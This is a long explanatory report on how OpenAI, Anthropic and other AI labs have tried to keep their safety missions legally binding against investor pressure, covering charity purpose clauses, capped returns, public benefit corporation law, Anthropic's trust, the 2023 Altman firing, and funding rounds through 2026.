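# Pressure on AI Labs to Keep Their Safety Missions Binding Against Investors

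## What did the AI labs promise, and what would make a promise binding?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the leading developers of advanced AI, and each has publicly said it builds AI to benefit humanity. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a charity in December 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the charity's control and capped what investors could earn from it. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a business whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a PBC, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects part of its board. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI,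 later started a competitor, xAI.

All of these companies need sums that only investors can supply, and investors want a return. At some point a safety measure will cost them money, which will test whether the promise binds them. Researchers, former employees, advocacy groups, donors and the attorneys general of two states have tried to hold the companies to their promises. What they can do depends on what a company promised and in which document, because the same sentence has very different legal force on a website and in a charity's founding certificate. Mission lock-in is any legal arrangement meant to stop a company's later owners or managers from dropping its founding purpose.

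### The founding documents

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015, and attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities. Under Article Third, the corporation exists only for charitable and educational purposes, specifically to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. That technology "will benefit the public", and OpenAI is to "seek to open source" it (release it for anyone to use and modify) "when applicable". The corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Under Article Fifth, all of OpenAI's property is irrevocably dedicated to those purposes, no director or other private person may profit from it, and if OpenAI closes, whatever remains must go to another charity or to a government.

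Neither article mentions safety. The registration form does, in a looser description of OpenAI's goals, which says it "wants to help the world build safe AI technology". In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI indicated that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organizations and no role in developing commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It has since done both, but the application only stated plans, and the certificate doesn't prohibit either activity.

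In April 2020 OpenAI amended its purpose clause. The newer wording says the purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted in *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter from law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI staff. The bar on private gain survived, but the clause that officials can enforce today is broader and vaguer than the original.

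OpenAI has also reworded the short mission statement in its annual tax returns, six times in nine years by one count (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The 2024 version no longer includes the word "safely" (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). This probably matters less in law than as a signal, because the shortened statement is almost word for word the purpose OpenAI had put in its certificate four years earlier, and a court would start from the certificate.

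The best-known safety promise is in the OpenAI Charter, a page of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and undertook to avoid uses of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that harm people or "unduly concentrate power". It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also argued that safety advocacy alone would not be enough and that it had to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, which gave it a reason to race despite its promise of restraint.

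OpenAI worried that late AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore made a stop-and-assist commitment. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and case-by-case agreements would set the details. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 OpenAI essay, still cited this commitment and the cap on returns as parts of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome.

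The commitment has an obvious weakness, because only OpenAI can decide whether a competitor is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close enough to AGI to trigger it. OpenAI can also write new principles whenever it likes, as it did in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention in them of stepping aside for anyone.

The Charter still has a little legal weight. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which the state accepted the October 2025 change, requires OpenAI's company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". A state lawyer could argue from that phrase that the Charter shows what OpenAI's mission means. But the explicit duty is only to publish the Charter, and an argument about interpretation is much weaker than a clause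 that orders OpenAI to stop.

Anthropic put its purpose in its certificate of incorporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, the company gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Google DeepMind's website has a very similar line, "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but no comparable legal form backs it. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares these statements with OpenAI's and argues that all three companies resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest in the end, whatever their structure. If that is right, the legal differences below have mattered little so far. The wording does not distinguish the three companies either, since any of them could adopt another's sentence without changing its plans. xAI's wording is different.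 The purpose it registered in Nevada, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded it, was "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe", which mentions neither safety nor who should benefit.

### Charities, companies and the right to sue

A nonprofit may earn money and own a profitable business, but it may not pass the earnings to the people who run it. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, outside investors in a for-profit company owned by a charity can take a share of the company's profits but typically cannot choose the charity's board members, because that would look like a conflict of interest. A nonprofit's charitable purpose is the public aim in its founding certificate. Directors must serve that purpose, and a state attorney general can enforce it.

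The directors' obligation is a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on behalf of someone or something other than oneself. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, but a charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe it to the charity's purpose. Hedley and colleagues base this on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision that held that the people in control of a charitable foundation "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

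A legal duty can be enforced in court only if someone has standing, the right to bring the claim. For nonprofits, typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of fiduciary duty, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Musk, an early donor, has tried to extend that right to donors and founders. OpenAI answers to two attorneys general: Delaware's, because it incorporated there, and California's, because California law covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in the state. Both offices regard their oversight as permanent. When they finished reviewing the 2025 change, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spoke in Delaware News (2025) of an "ongoing duty to hold OpenAI accountable".

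A PBC is a for-profit corporation with shareholders, and most of ordinary company law applies to it. But the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Unlike a charity, which may make profits in order to serve its purpose, a PBC has profit as one of its purposes.

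OpenAI now has both a nonprofit foundation and a public benefit corporation (PBC). *Our structure* describes a Foundation that controls the company, shares its mission and holds ordinary stock in it, a stake that The Fletcher School puts at 26%. The Charter's line about a fiduciary duty to humanity is a fair summary of what the Foundation's directors owe, but Delaware's statute rules out such a duty for a PBC's directors.

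### Ranking the ways to bind a promise

How firmly an arrangement binds depends on who can change it, who can enforce it and the consequences of a breach. The table ranks the arrangements from strongest to weakest.

| Arrangement | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What a breach leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's purpose clause (OpenAI Foundation) | The charity's directors, under state supervision | State attorneys general; the charity's directors | A court can block or undo the act and remove directors |
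| Control of board seats (the Foundation over OpenAI's company) | The charity's board | The charity's board | Company directors lose their seats |
| Cap on returns (OpenAI, 2019–2025) | The charity and the investors, by agreement | The charity, which is owed the excess | A claim for money |
| Special shares in a trust (Anthropic) | Trustees and stockholders together, or a large majority of stockholders alone | Trustees, by replacing directors | Company directors lose their seats |
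| PBC status | The board and a majority of the voting shares, by default | Stockholders above a set holding | A lawsuit that directors will usually win |
| Voluntary policy (OpenAI's Charter, a safety policy) | The company | Nobody | Bad publicity |

The purpose clause comes first because its main enforcer is a public official who has no money in the company and can go to court. But the directors can vote to change the clause. Under the bylaws OpenAI adopted in January 2016, they are the corporation's only members, so the same few people choose their successors and vote on amendments to the certificate. They cannot redirect the charity's existing assets as easily, because a charity must use gifts for the purposes for which it received them.

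Breach is also hard to prove when the purpose is as broad as benefiting all of humanity, because a board could defend either launching a product or withholding it. Hedley and colleagues argued in April 2025 that giving up control of the company would so plainly threaten the purpose that the charity had no legal power to do it. In a letter to California's attorney general the next month, OpenAI (2025) denied that it had breached any charitable trust and called such claims baseless in fact and law. If an attorney general decides not to act, members of the public cannot sue in the official's place.

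Whoever appoints a company's directors can replace them quickly, without having to prove a breach in court. At OpenAI, a charity holds that power, so an attorney general can question how the charity uses it, or a decision to give it up. But a dismissal may not last, even when the board has the legal right to make it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days, after employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes from this that staff and suppliers with a stake in future profits can threaten a mission more than ordinary shareholders do.

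A cap on returns is a number, so checking compliance means comparing an investor's returns with the limit, not deciding what benefits humanity. Investors could not lift OpenAI's cap without the charity's agreement, and the charity could not properly give away something valuable for nothing. But the cap restricted only returns, so a company could respect it and still release a dangerous model. OpenAI's case for the cap was indirect. If returns were limited, nobody would have a reason to "capture value without bound" and take catastrophic risks on the way. Investors who stand to gain from removing a cap will also keep asking for its removal, and in 2025 OpenAI's investors succeeded in having theirs removed.

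Anthropic's trust resembles OpenAI's charity in that disinterested people choose directors, but it is less binding because stockholders can bypass it and no public official enforces it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the original design as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which they call a "failsafe" for stockholders. Under that design, only the company and large, long-standing stockholders could sue to enforce the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that this is odd, since stockholders might well sue trustees who hurt the company but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed a risky and profitable product. The 2026 listing added a share class that gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the general vote, and Mowshowitz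 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A voluntary policy is the least binding kind of promise, even when its wording is the strictest. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). In its 2026 principles, OpenAI pledges to be open about when and how they change, which amounts to a promise of notice.

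Companies can combine these arrangements. OpenAI today has the purpose clause, the board seats, PBC status and voluntary policies. Anthropic has the trust, PBC status and voluntary policies. Google DeepMind has only voluntary policies.

### Why a PBC's duty is weak in practice

OpenAI's company and Anthropic are both PBCs, but the law requires less of a PBC than the name suggests. Directors must balance several interests, and the Delaware Code doesn't say how much weight each should get. A board therefore complies whether it gives safety a great deal of weight or very little. If the balance is challenged, directors have met their duty so long as they were informed, had no personal conflict, and did not decide in a way that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", and few business decisions are bad enough to fail that last test. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count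 as a conflict, so a director whose wealth rises with the share price can still count as disinterested.

Even a director who gets the balance wrong will rarely have to pay damages. Two other sections of Delaware law let companies free directors from damages and cover their legal costs. Under those sections, a failure to balance by a director with no conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the certificate says otherwise. A plaintiff could still ask a court to stop or reverse a decision.

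Only stockholders who hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares can sue directors for neglecting the company's mission. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Someone harmed by an unsafe AI system may have other claims against the company, but cannot sue over the directors' neglect of the mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put OpenAI's value at around $500 billion in late 2025, which makes a 2% holding worth about $10 billion. Hedley and colleagues warned that people with that much at stake would sue to shift the balance toward profit.

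Stockholders of a listed company can sue with a far smaller stake, either 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Two percent of that is $30 billion, so the listing cut the stake needed to sue by a factor of 15,000. A foundation or a group of worried investors could now afford a large enough stake to sue Anthropic's board for neglecting safety. They would still need evidence that no sensible person would have approved the board's decision. A PBC has to report on its public benefit only once every two years, only to stockholders, and against standards its own board has picked. It doesn't have to publish the report or use an outside certifier.

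The public benefit corporation (PBC) form does give legal protection to directors who want to protect the mission. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than advisers thought the company was worth, so in Gadinis's view the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. A PBC's board could have weighed that concern. Some scholars doubt that the protection adds much, because courts already defer to the boards of ordinary companies on most decisions. Either way, it helps only if the directors care about the mission. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

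The weakness comes from Delaware's statute and is not inherent in benefit corporations. According to the Future of Life Institute, Nevada, where xAI registered, lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, and Delaware does not. A Delaware company can also bind itself more tightly through its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI did so under its 2025 agreement with California. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. California can take disputes over the agreement to a court in San Francisco.

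## Why does raising money for frontier training weaken a safety mission?

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day, costs far more than donors have been willing to give, so labs depend on investors. A lab's founding documents may still let the board put the mission first, but doing so at investors' expense will also hurt suppliers and employees, and all three groups can hurt the company in return.

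### How the pressure builds up

OpenAI's founders thought donations would be enough. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to California while the state was reviewing its plans, explains why they were wrong. Early research had shown that progress depended mainly on computing power, and GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took more than 17,000 times as much of it as GPT-1 had two years earlier. By 2018 the board had seen that rising costs threatened the whole project, while for-profit competitors were putting billions into the same research. OpenAI also had to match those competitors' pay for engineers.

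Investors could cover both bills, but unlike donors, they want a predictable return. A board that might shelve a profitable product for ethical reasons makes a company's future earnings hard to estimate. Investors who dislike this can refuse to provide the additional money a growing lab soon needs, without having to sue. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who notes that venture capitalists invest in stages and can use each stage to press a company to give safety less priority.

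The companies that supply chips and data centers have similar leverage over a lab, because it can't train models without them. Microsoft was both OpenAI's main supplier and its main investor. It built customized supercomputers for the company and invested billions of dollars in it.

Employees also gain power. A lab that competes with Google for researchers has to offer them a financial stake in the company, so their wealth rises and falls with its valuation. Someone who joined for the mission then has a financial reason to oppose decisions that serve it but lower the valuation. Their opposition matters because the lab depends on their knowledge, which they can take to a competitor within days.

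Nobody on the mission's side has comparable leverage. The mission is meant to benefit humanity, which holds no shares, supplies no chips and cannot resign. An attorney general can go to court, but a case takes months or years, while a funding round can collapse in a week. Fried and Reiter add that a company cannot write a bonus scheme for benefiting humanity, because the goal is too open-ended to measure. A mission guardian, meaning a person or body empowered to override investors for the sake of a company's stated mission, therefore has little except personal conviction to help it resist this pressure. Fried and Reiter accept the usual criticism that guardians might do too little, but they think guardians can also do too much, and they put OpenAI's 2023 board in that category.

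### The capped-profit company

OpenAI tried to raise money from investors without giving them this kind of power. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, and moved most of its staff there, about 100 people. The nonprofit managed the partnership, and investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the profits without running the business. OpenAI (2019) described the arrangement as "capped-profit" and said it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years.

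Each investor agreed in advance to cap its return at a multiple of the sum invested. For the first round, the multiple was 100. TechCrunch explained at the time that a $10 million investment would reach its cap only after producing $1 billion. In simplified terms, the investor keeps everything up to that point, and the nonprofit gets everything beyond it.

| Profit the stake earns over its life | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
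|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. On that assumption, nearly all the wealth from AGI would go to a charity.

The table also shows that the cap changes an investor's incentives only near the hundredfold mark, which very few investments ever reach. An investor whose stake has earned 20 times its cost wants the next dollar of profit as much as an ordinary shareholder would. According to TechCrunch, some people worried in 2019 that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups. The cap was a strong way to share out an enormous success, but it did very little to reduce the pressure for profit in the years before one.

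OpenAI had other protections for those years. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and the paperwork opened with this warning in a purple box. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the partnership, and only directors without one could vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. These protections would have made it hard for a disappointed investor to win a lawsuit, but they could not stop an investor from refusing to fund the next round or an engineer from resigning.

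In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would focus on research rather than commercial products for the time being. It hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to produce a return. But soon afterward, in July 2019, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, saw no contradiction. He told Fortune (2019) that licensing would pay for the research and that OpenAI would refuse to license a technology if doing so went against the mission. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, saw the company shift its focus from research toward products during her years there, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

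### The board that fired Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him as a director. It also removed Brockman as chairman. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The board was very well placed to protect the mission, because the outsiders held no equity in OpenAI and nobody disputed the board's legal right to choose the chief executive.

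In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples. It also said its "fundamental governance responsibility" was to advance the mission and preserve the principles of the Charter. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. He was back five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

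The threat worked because refusing it would have left the charity in control of a company with almost no researchers. The researchers would have gone on building the same technology at Microsoft, with no charity above them and no cap on anyone's returns. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have decided that taking Altman back would do less damage. The staff had changed which decision served the mission, so the directors could have taken him back without losing their resolve or being greedy.

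Money was part of the employees' motive, but how large a part is disputed. At the time, OpenAI was in the middle of a tender offer, in which outside investors buy shares from employees. At a private company, such an offer may be an employee's only chance to sell their shares. A group of California nonprofits later told the state's attorney general that the staff had acted to protect their financial stakes. OpenAI's lawyers responded with a letter that didn't mention the tender offer. They wrote that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim" and no reason to doubt the employees' sincerity.

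*What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article first published in the newsletter Obsolete, quotes a former employee who had signed the staff letter and disagreed with the lawyers. "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included," the person wrote, adding that colleagues had openly discussed what the crisis would do to the sale. The person also said that many signatories did not really trust Altman, but signed because they thought the company would otherwise die. This is one anonymous account, and it doesn't show that greed alone drove the revolt, since someone with no shares might have signed to save the company. But the shares gave hundreds of people the same interest at the same moment, which probably helped them act together so quickly.

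Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it mattered too, because the threat of mass resignation would have been much less believable without a large company ready to hire everyone. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about those days at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted a claim that Microsoft's side had been "instrumental" both in the reinstatement and in choosing the new board. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said Nadella's testimony showed only that Microsoft was a partner. OpenAI had earlier told California that Microsoft never controlled it. That is true of votes, but a company without votes can still decide how a dispute ends if the employees would all leave to join it.

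Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Accounts differ on how willingly Toner and McCauley left. The Mendocino Voice reported that two independent directors resigned, while CBS News wrote that the pair were "ousted". Altman later rejoined the board. Within months OpenAI had added five independent directors, a whistleblower hotline and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, and it told California that the nonprofit had come out of the episode "stronger than ever". The former employee who spoke to Obsolete called that claim false and said Altman's loyalists dominated the new board. OpenAI and the former employee could both be partly right. The written rules are better, but every new director knows that most of the directors who last used the board's main power, firing the CEO, lost their seats.

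### Was it a dispute about safety?

The directors who dismissed Altman have mostly talked about honesty. Toner and McCauley gave evidence in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*, reported that the board had been concerned about Altman's lack of honesty. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his own concerns for about a year before the dismissal. Many people have read the dismissal as a safety-minded board trying to stop a reckless company. Fried and Reiter make this claim more cautiously, writing that the directors apparently acted at least partly because they thought the safety mission required it.

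Murati similarly testified that she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Musk's lawyer told Altman that all four of these witnesses had said under oath that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but did not agree (The Mendocino Voice). He also told the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and had misled nobody at the company (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

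The sworn evidence favors the directors' explanation over the popular one, though it came out in a case brought by a competitor who wanted Altman to look dishonest. The two explanations are also related. Outside directors meet only occasionally and learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive. If they can't trust those reports, they can't tell whether a product is safe to release, and their power to stop a release is of little use.

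On a podcast that came up at the trial, Altman also called the outcome "its own kind of governance failure", saying that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", according to California Insider. Under questioning from OpenAI's own lawyer, he added that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is legally correct. No court or shareholder overruled the directors, and they signed every decision themselves.

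The board also weakened its own position by giving the staff one sentence of explanation for removing a popular leader. Directors who had published their evidence, or had won over senior researchers beforehand, might have kept more of the staff. The episode is therefore weak evidence that no board could win such a fight, but much better evidence that a legal right to dismiss a leader does not decide the outcome on its own, even when the directors have no money at stake.

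### Investors write conditions on OpenAI's structure

After OpenAI's nonprofit board fired CEO Sam Altman in November 2023, investors were reportedly uneasy that the board could do the same thing again. In its next two large funding rounds, OpenAI agreed to terms that would cost it money if it did not change its structure.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) described it as the largest venture capital deal on record. Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change to a for-profit structure within two years. Other reports gave the same deadline but described the penalty differently. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reported that only some investors had such terms, which let them renegotiate or withdraw. The Peak, relying on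 documents seen by The New York Times, reported that the investment would turn into debt.

Any of these penalties would have hurt OpenAI. According to CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University, the company expected revenue of $3.7 billion that year and a loss of about $5 billion. OpenAI could have repaid $6.6 billion only by finding new investors, who would probably have had the same objections as the old ones.

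The timing of this round suggests that investors fear a mass departure more than the loss of a few senior people at a time. Murati and two leading researchers had announced a week earlier that they were leaving, amid reports of conflict between OpenAI's product and safety teams. ITPro counted only two of the eleven founders still at work, excluding Brockman, who was on leave. Investors still funded a record round. In 2023, when nearly everyone threatened to leave together, the board gave way within days.

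The second set of terms came from the Japanese investment company SoftBank. According to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank agreed on March 31, 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. The first $10 billion was due in April. Another $30 billion would follow in December, but only if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances. Otherwise the second payment would shrink to $10 billion, so keeping the old structure would have cost OpenAI $20 billion.

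In finance, a waterfall is the order in which claimants receive a company's profits. At OpenAI, profits went first to investors, up to their caps, and then to the nonprofit. Recapitalizing meant replacing the investors' capped claims with ordinary shares, which have no cap on returns. SoftBank bought rights that would convert into shares of a new company after OpenAI made this change, so the contract was written on the assumption that the change would happen.

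OpenAI's cap on investor returns was as high as 100 times the investment, but it was probably much lower for later investors, because OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected the multiple to fall in future rounds. Someone who invested at a $157 billion valuation would have needed OpenAI to be worth nearly $16 trillion to make a hundredfold return. Only a much lower cap could have limited that investor's profit and been worth paying to remove.

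SoftBank's published condition does not mention the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. This mattered in May 2025, when OpenAI dropped its plan to end that control after a public campaign and talks with two attorneys general. SoftBank's finance chief told investors that from SoftBank's point of view "nothing has really changed".

That same month OpenAI's lawyers told California that "many potential investors" had declined to take part in recent rounds because of its structure, and that the investments it did obtain depended on changing the structure soon. They blamed the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", which describes what investors were buying, not who supervised the company. That is a narrower claim than the admission critics saw in the letter, that nonprofit oversight scares investors away. The lawyers also had a reason to stress the difficulty, since they were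 writing to an official who could block the plan. The Obsolete article points out that Bloomberg had reported the October 2024 round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than OpenAI wanted. Some investors may have walked away while others competed to get in, in which case the structure had made money more expensive to raise but not unavailable.

OpenAI completed its recapitalization in October 2025, when its company became a public benefit corporation. SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its share on December 26. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) gives the total investment as $41 billion, including $11 billion from outside co-investors, which was more than planned. All of these investors knew that a charity would keep appointing the company's directors.

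One explanation is that the cap had been the real obstacle and investors can accept a charity being in charge. Another is that after November 2023 they no longer expected the charity to use its power against them. The payments fit either explanation. Only the investors' reaction to a Foundation decision that cost them money could show which is right.

The evidence on whether investors caused the recapitalization is unusually direct. Their contracts specified the change, set a deadline and made a sum of money depend on it, and OpenAI met the deadline. But OpenAI's executives negotiated those contracts, and they also wanted a simpler structure. Once the contracts were signed, the executives could use the conditions to tell the board and the attorneys general that refusing would cost billions. OpenAI made that argument in its letter to California.

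### The argument that the mission needs the money

The companies have a serious reply, which is that somebody will build AGI whether or not a careful lab takes part. The people who train the most capable models decide how to test them, when to release them and with what safeguards. They also encounter new dangers first and can show governments what is possible. A lab without a frontier model can publish research and give advice, but others are free to ignore it. If staying at the frontier takes tens of billions of dollars and only investors have that much, turning them away leaves the important decisions to companies that never committed to a safety mission.

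OpenAI argued to California that it needed capital to fulfill its charitable purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. On this view, a charity that avoids wrongdoing but lacks the money to compete while others build AGI has not fulfilled that purpose. Its directors may even have a duty to raise capital, because they must pursue the purpose effectively as well as avoid betraying it. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to the competition in 2025, when Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion and Google $75 billion, and Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion. They warned that AGI might otherwise end up with "a few powerful individuals and entities" that had no particular concern for the public.

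OpenAI's history gives the argument some support. Musk left the board in 2018. Altman testified that Musk had lost faith in the project and had written in an email that it would never be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind, Google's AI lab. In 2019 OpenAI began to raise private capital, and it later released the most widely used AI product in the world. Some of OpenAI's critics also accept the basic point. The former employees who backed Musk's lawsuit described the 2019 structure, a charity in control of for-profit companies, as "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". They objected to removing the safeguards, not to raising money.

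The argument for staying at the frontier has no natural stopping point. In 2019 it justified taking investors' money under a cap on returns, and in 2025 it justified removing the cap. It would apply equally well to removing any other safeguard that competitors lack and investors dislike. A lab that accepts the argument every time will stay at the frontier, but it may end up no different from the companies it was meant to counterbalance. Being at the frontier helps the mission only if the lab at some point does something a purely commercial company would not, which will normally cost its investors money.

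The argument is also partly circular. OpenAI cited Google's and Meta's budgets as its reason for needing more capital, and those companies can cite OpenAI's. Each funding round raises the cost of staying competitive for every lab, including any that would rather go slower.

Fried and Reiter expect that if one lab with mission guardians gives up a profitable opportunity, labs without guardians will take it, so the public gains little. This supports the companies' claim that a small, principled lab changes nothing, but it also means that a large one acting alone may not change much. That weakens any justification for the fundraising that relies on the lab's future restraint. The case for raising capital is strongest where a leading lab can move the whole industry, for example by setting a standard that others copy or by supporting regulation that also binds its competitors.

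### How much money the labs need in 2026

On March 31, 2026, OpenAI announced a round of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The round was more than 18 times the size of its record deal of October 2024. OpenAI (2026) wrote, "This is commercial scale, and it is mission scale." It argued that the fastest way to spread the benefits of AI is to get useful tools to people early, and ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If that is right, selling the product and serving the mission are nearly the same activity. In 2019 OpenAI had put off the question of returns until after AGI. By the time of the 2026 round it was testing advertisements, which within six weeks were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year.

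Three companies provided about 90% of the round. Amazon committed $50 billion, and SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $30 billion each. OpenAI trains its models on Nvidia's chips and rents computing power from Amazon, so two of its largest new shareholders are also suppliers it can't easily do without. SoftBank expected its total investment to reach $64.6 billion, for about 13% of OpenAI, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

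This money also came with conditions on the company's future. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. While the 2024 and 2025 terms had rewarded OpenAI for removing its cap, Amazon's reward it for going public, which would bring in many more shareholders with no tie to the mission.

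Even $122 billion did not last OpenAI long. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). At that rate, the whole 2024 round would cover about six weeks. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put its commitments for chips and data centers at more than $665 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at its autumn 2026 rate of $50 billion a year. Commitments on that scale limit a board directly. OpenAI has promised to buy the computing power whether or not its next model is safe to sell, so a long delay would leave it with the bills but without the income.

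Anthropic's finances are less strained, but it also depends on capital. Lévesque cites the company's securities filing, which reports an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. In November it raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public.

OpenAI has meanwhile found money harder to get. In September 2026 it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. It lowered the target to $20 billion after weak demand, and by early November it had received $11 billion, less than one quarter's operating loss, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors complained that OpenAI burned cash too fast and disclosed too little about its finances. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing. This is a practical problem for a board considering holding back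 a model, because its investors can now buy shares in another leading lab on any trading day.

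## What pressure have researchers and former staff brought?

A lab needs researchers as much as it needs investors, so staff who care about safety ought to be able to push back. They can resign, tell the public what they know, give evidence in court or sign joint statements. OpenAI's employees have tried all of these since 2020. In November 2023 nearly all of them acted together and showed how much power they have, but they used it to bring back Sam Altman.

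### Leaving to found a competitor

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. The next year he founded Anthropic with former colleagues who wanted a company that gave safety higher priority. They gave up good jobs at a leading lab for a startup with no product. Anthropic's later success has made them very rich, but they could not have counted on that.

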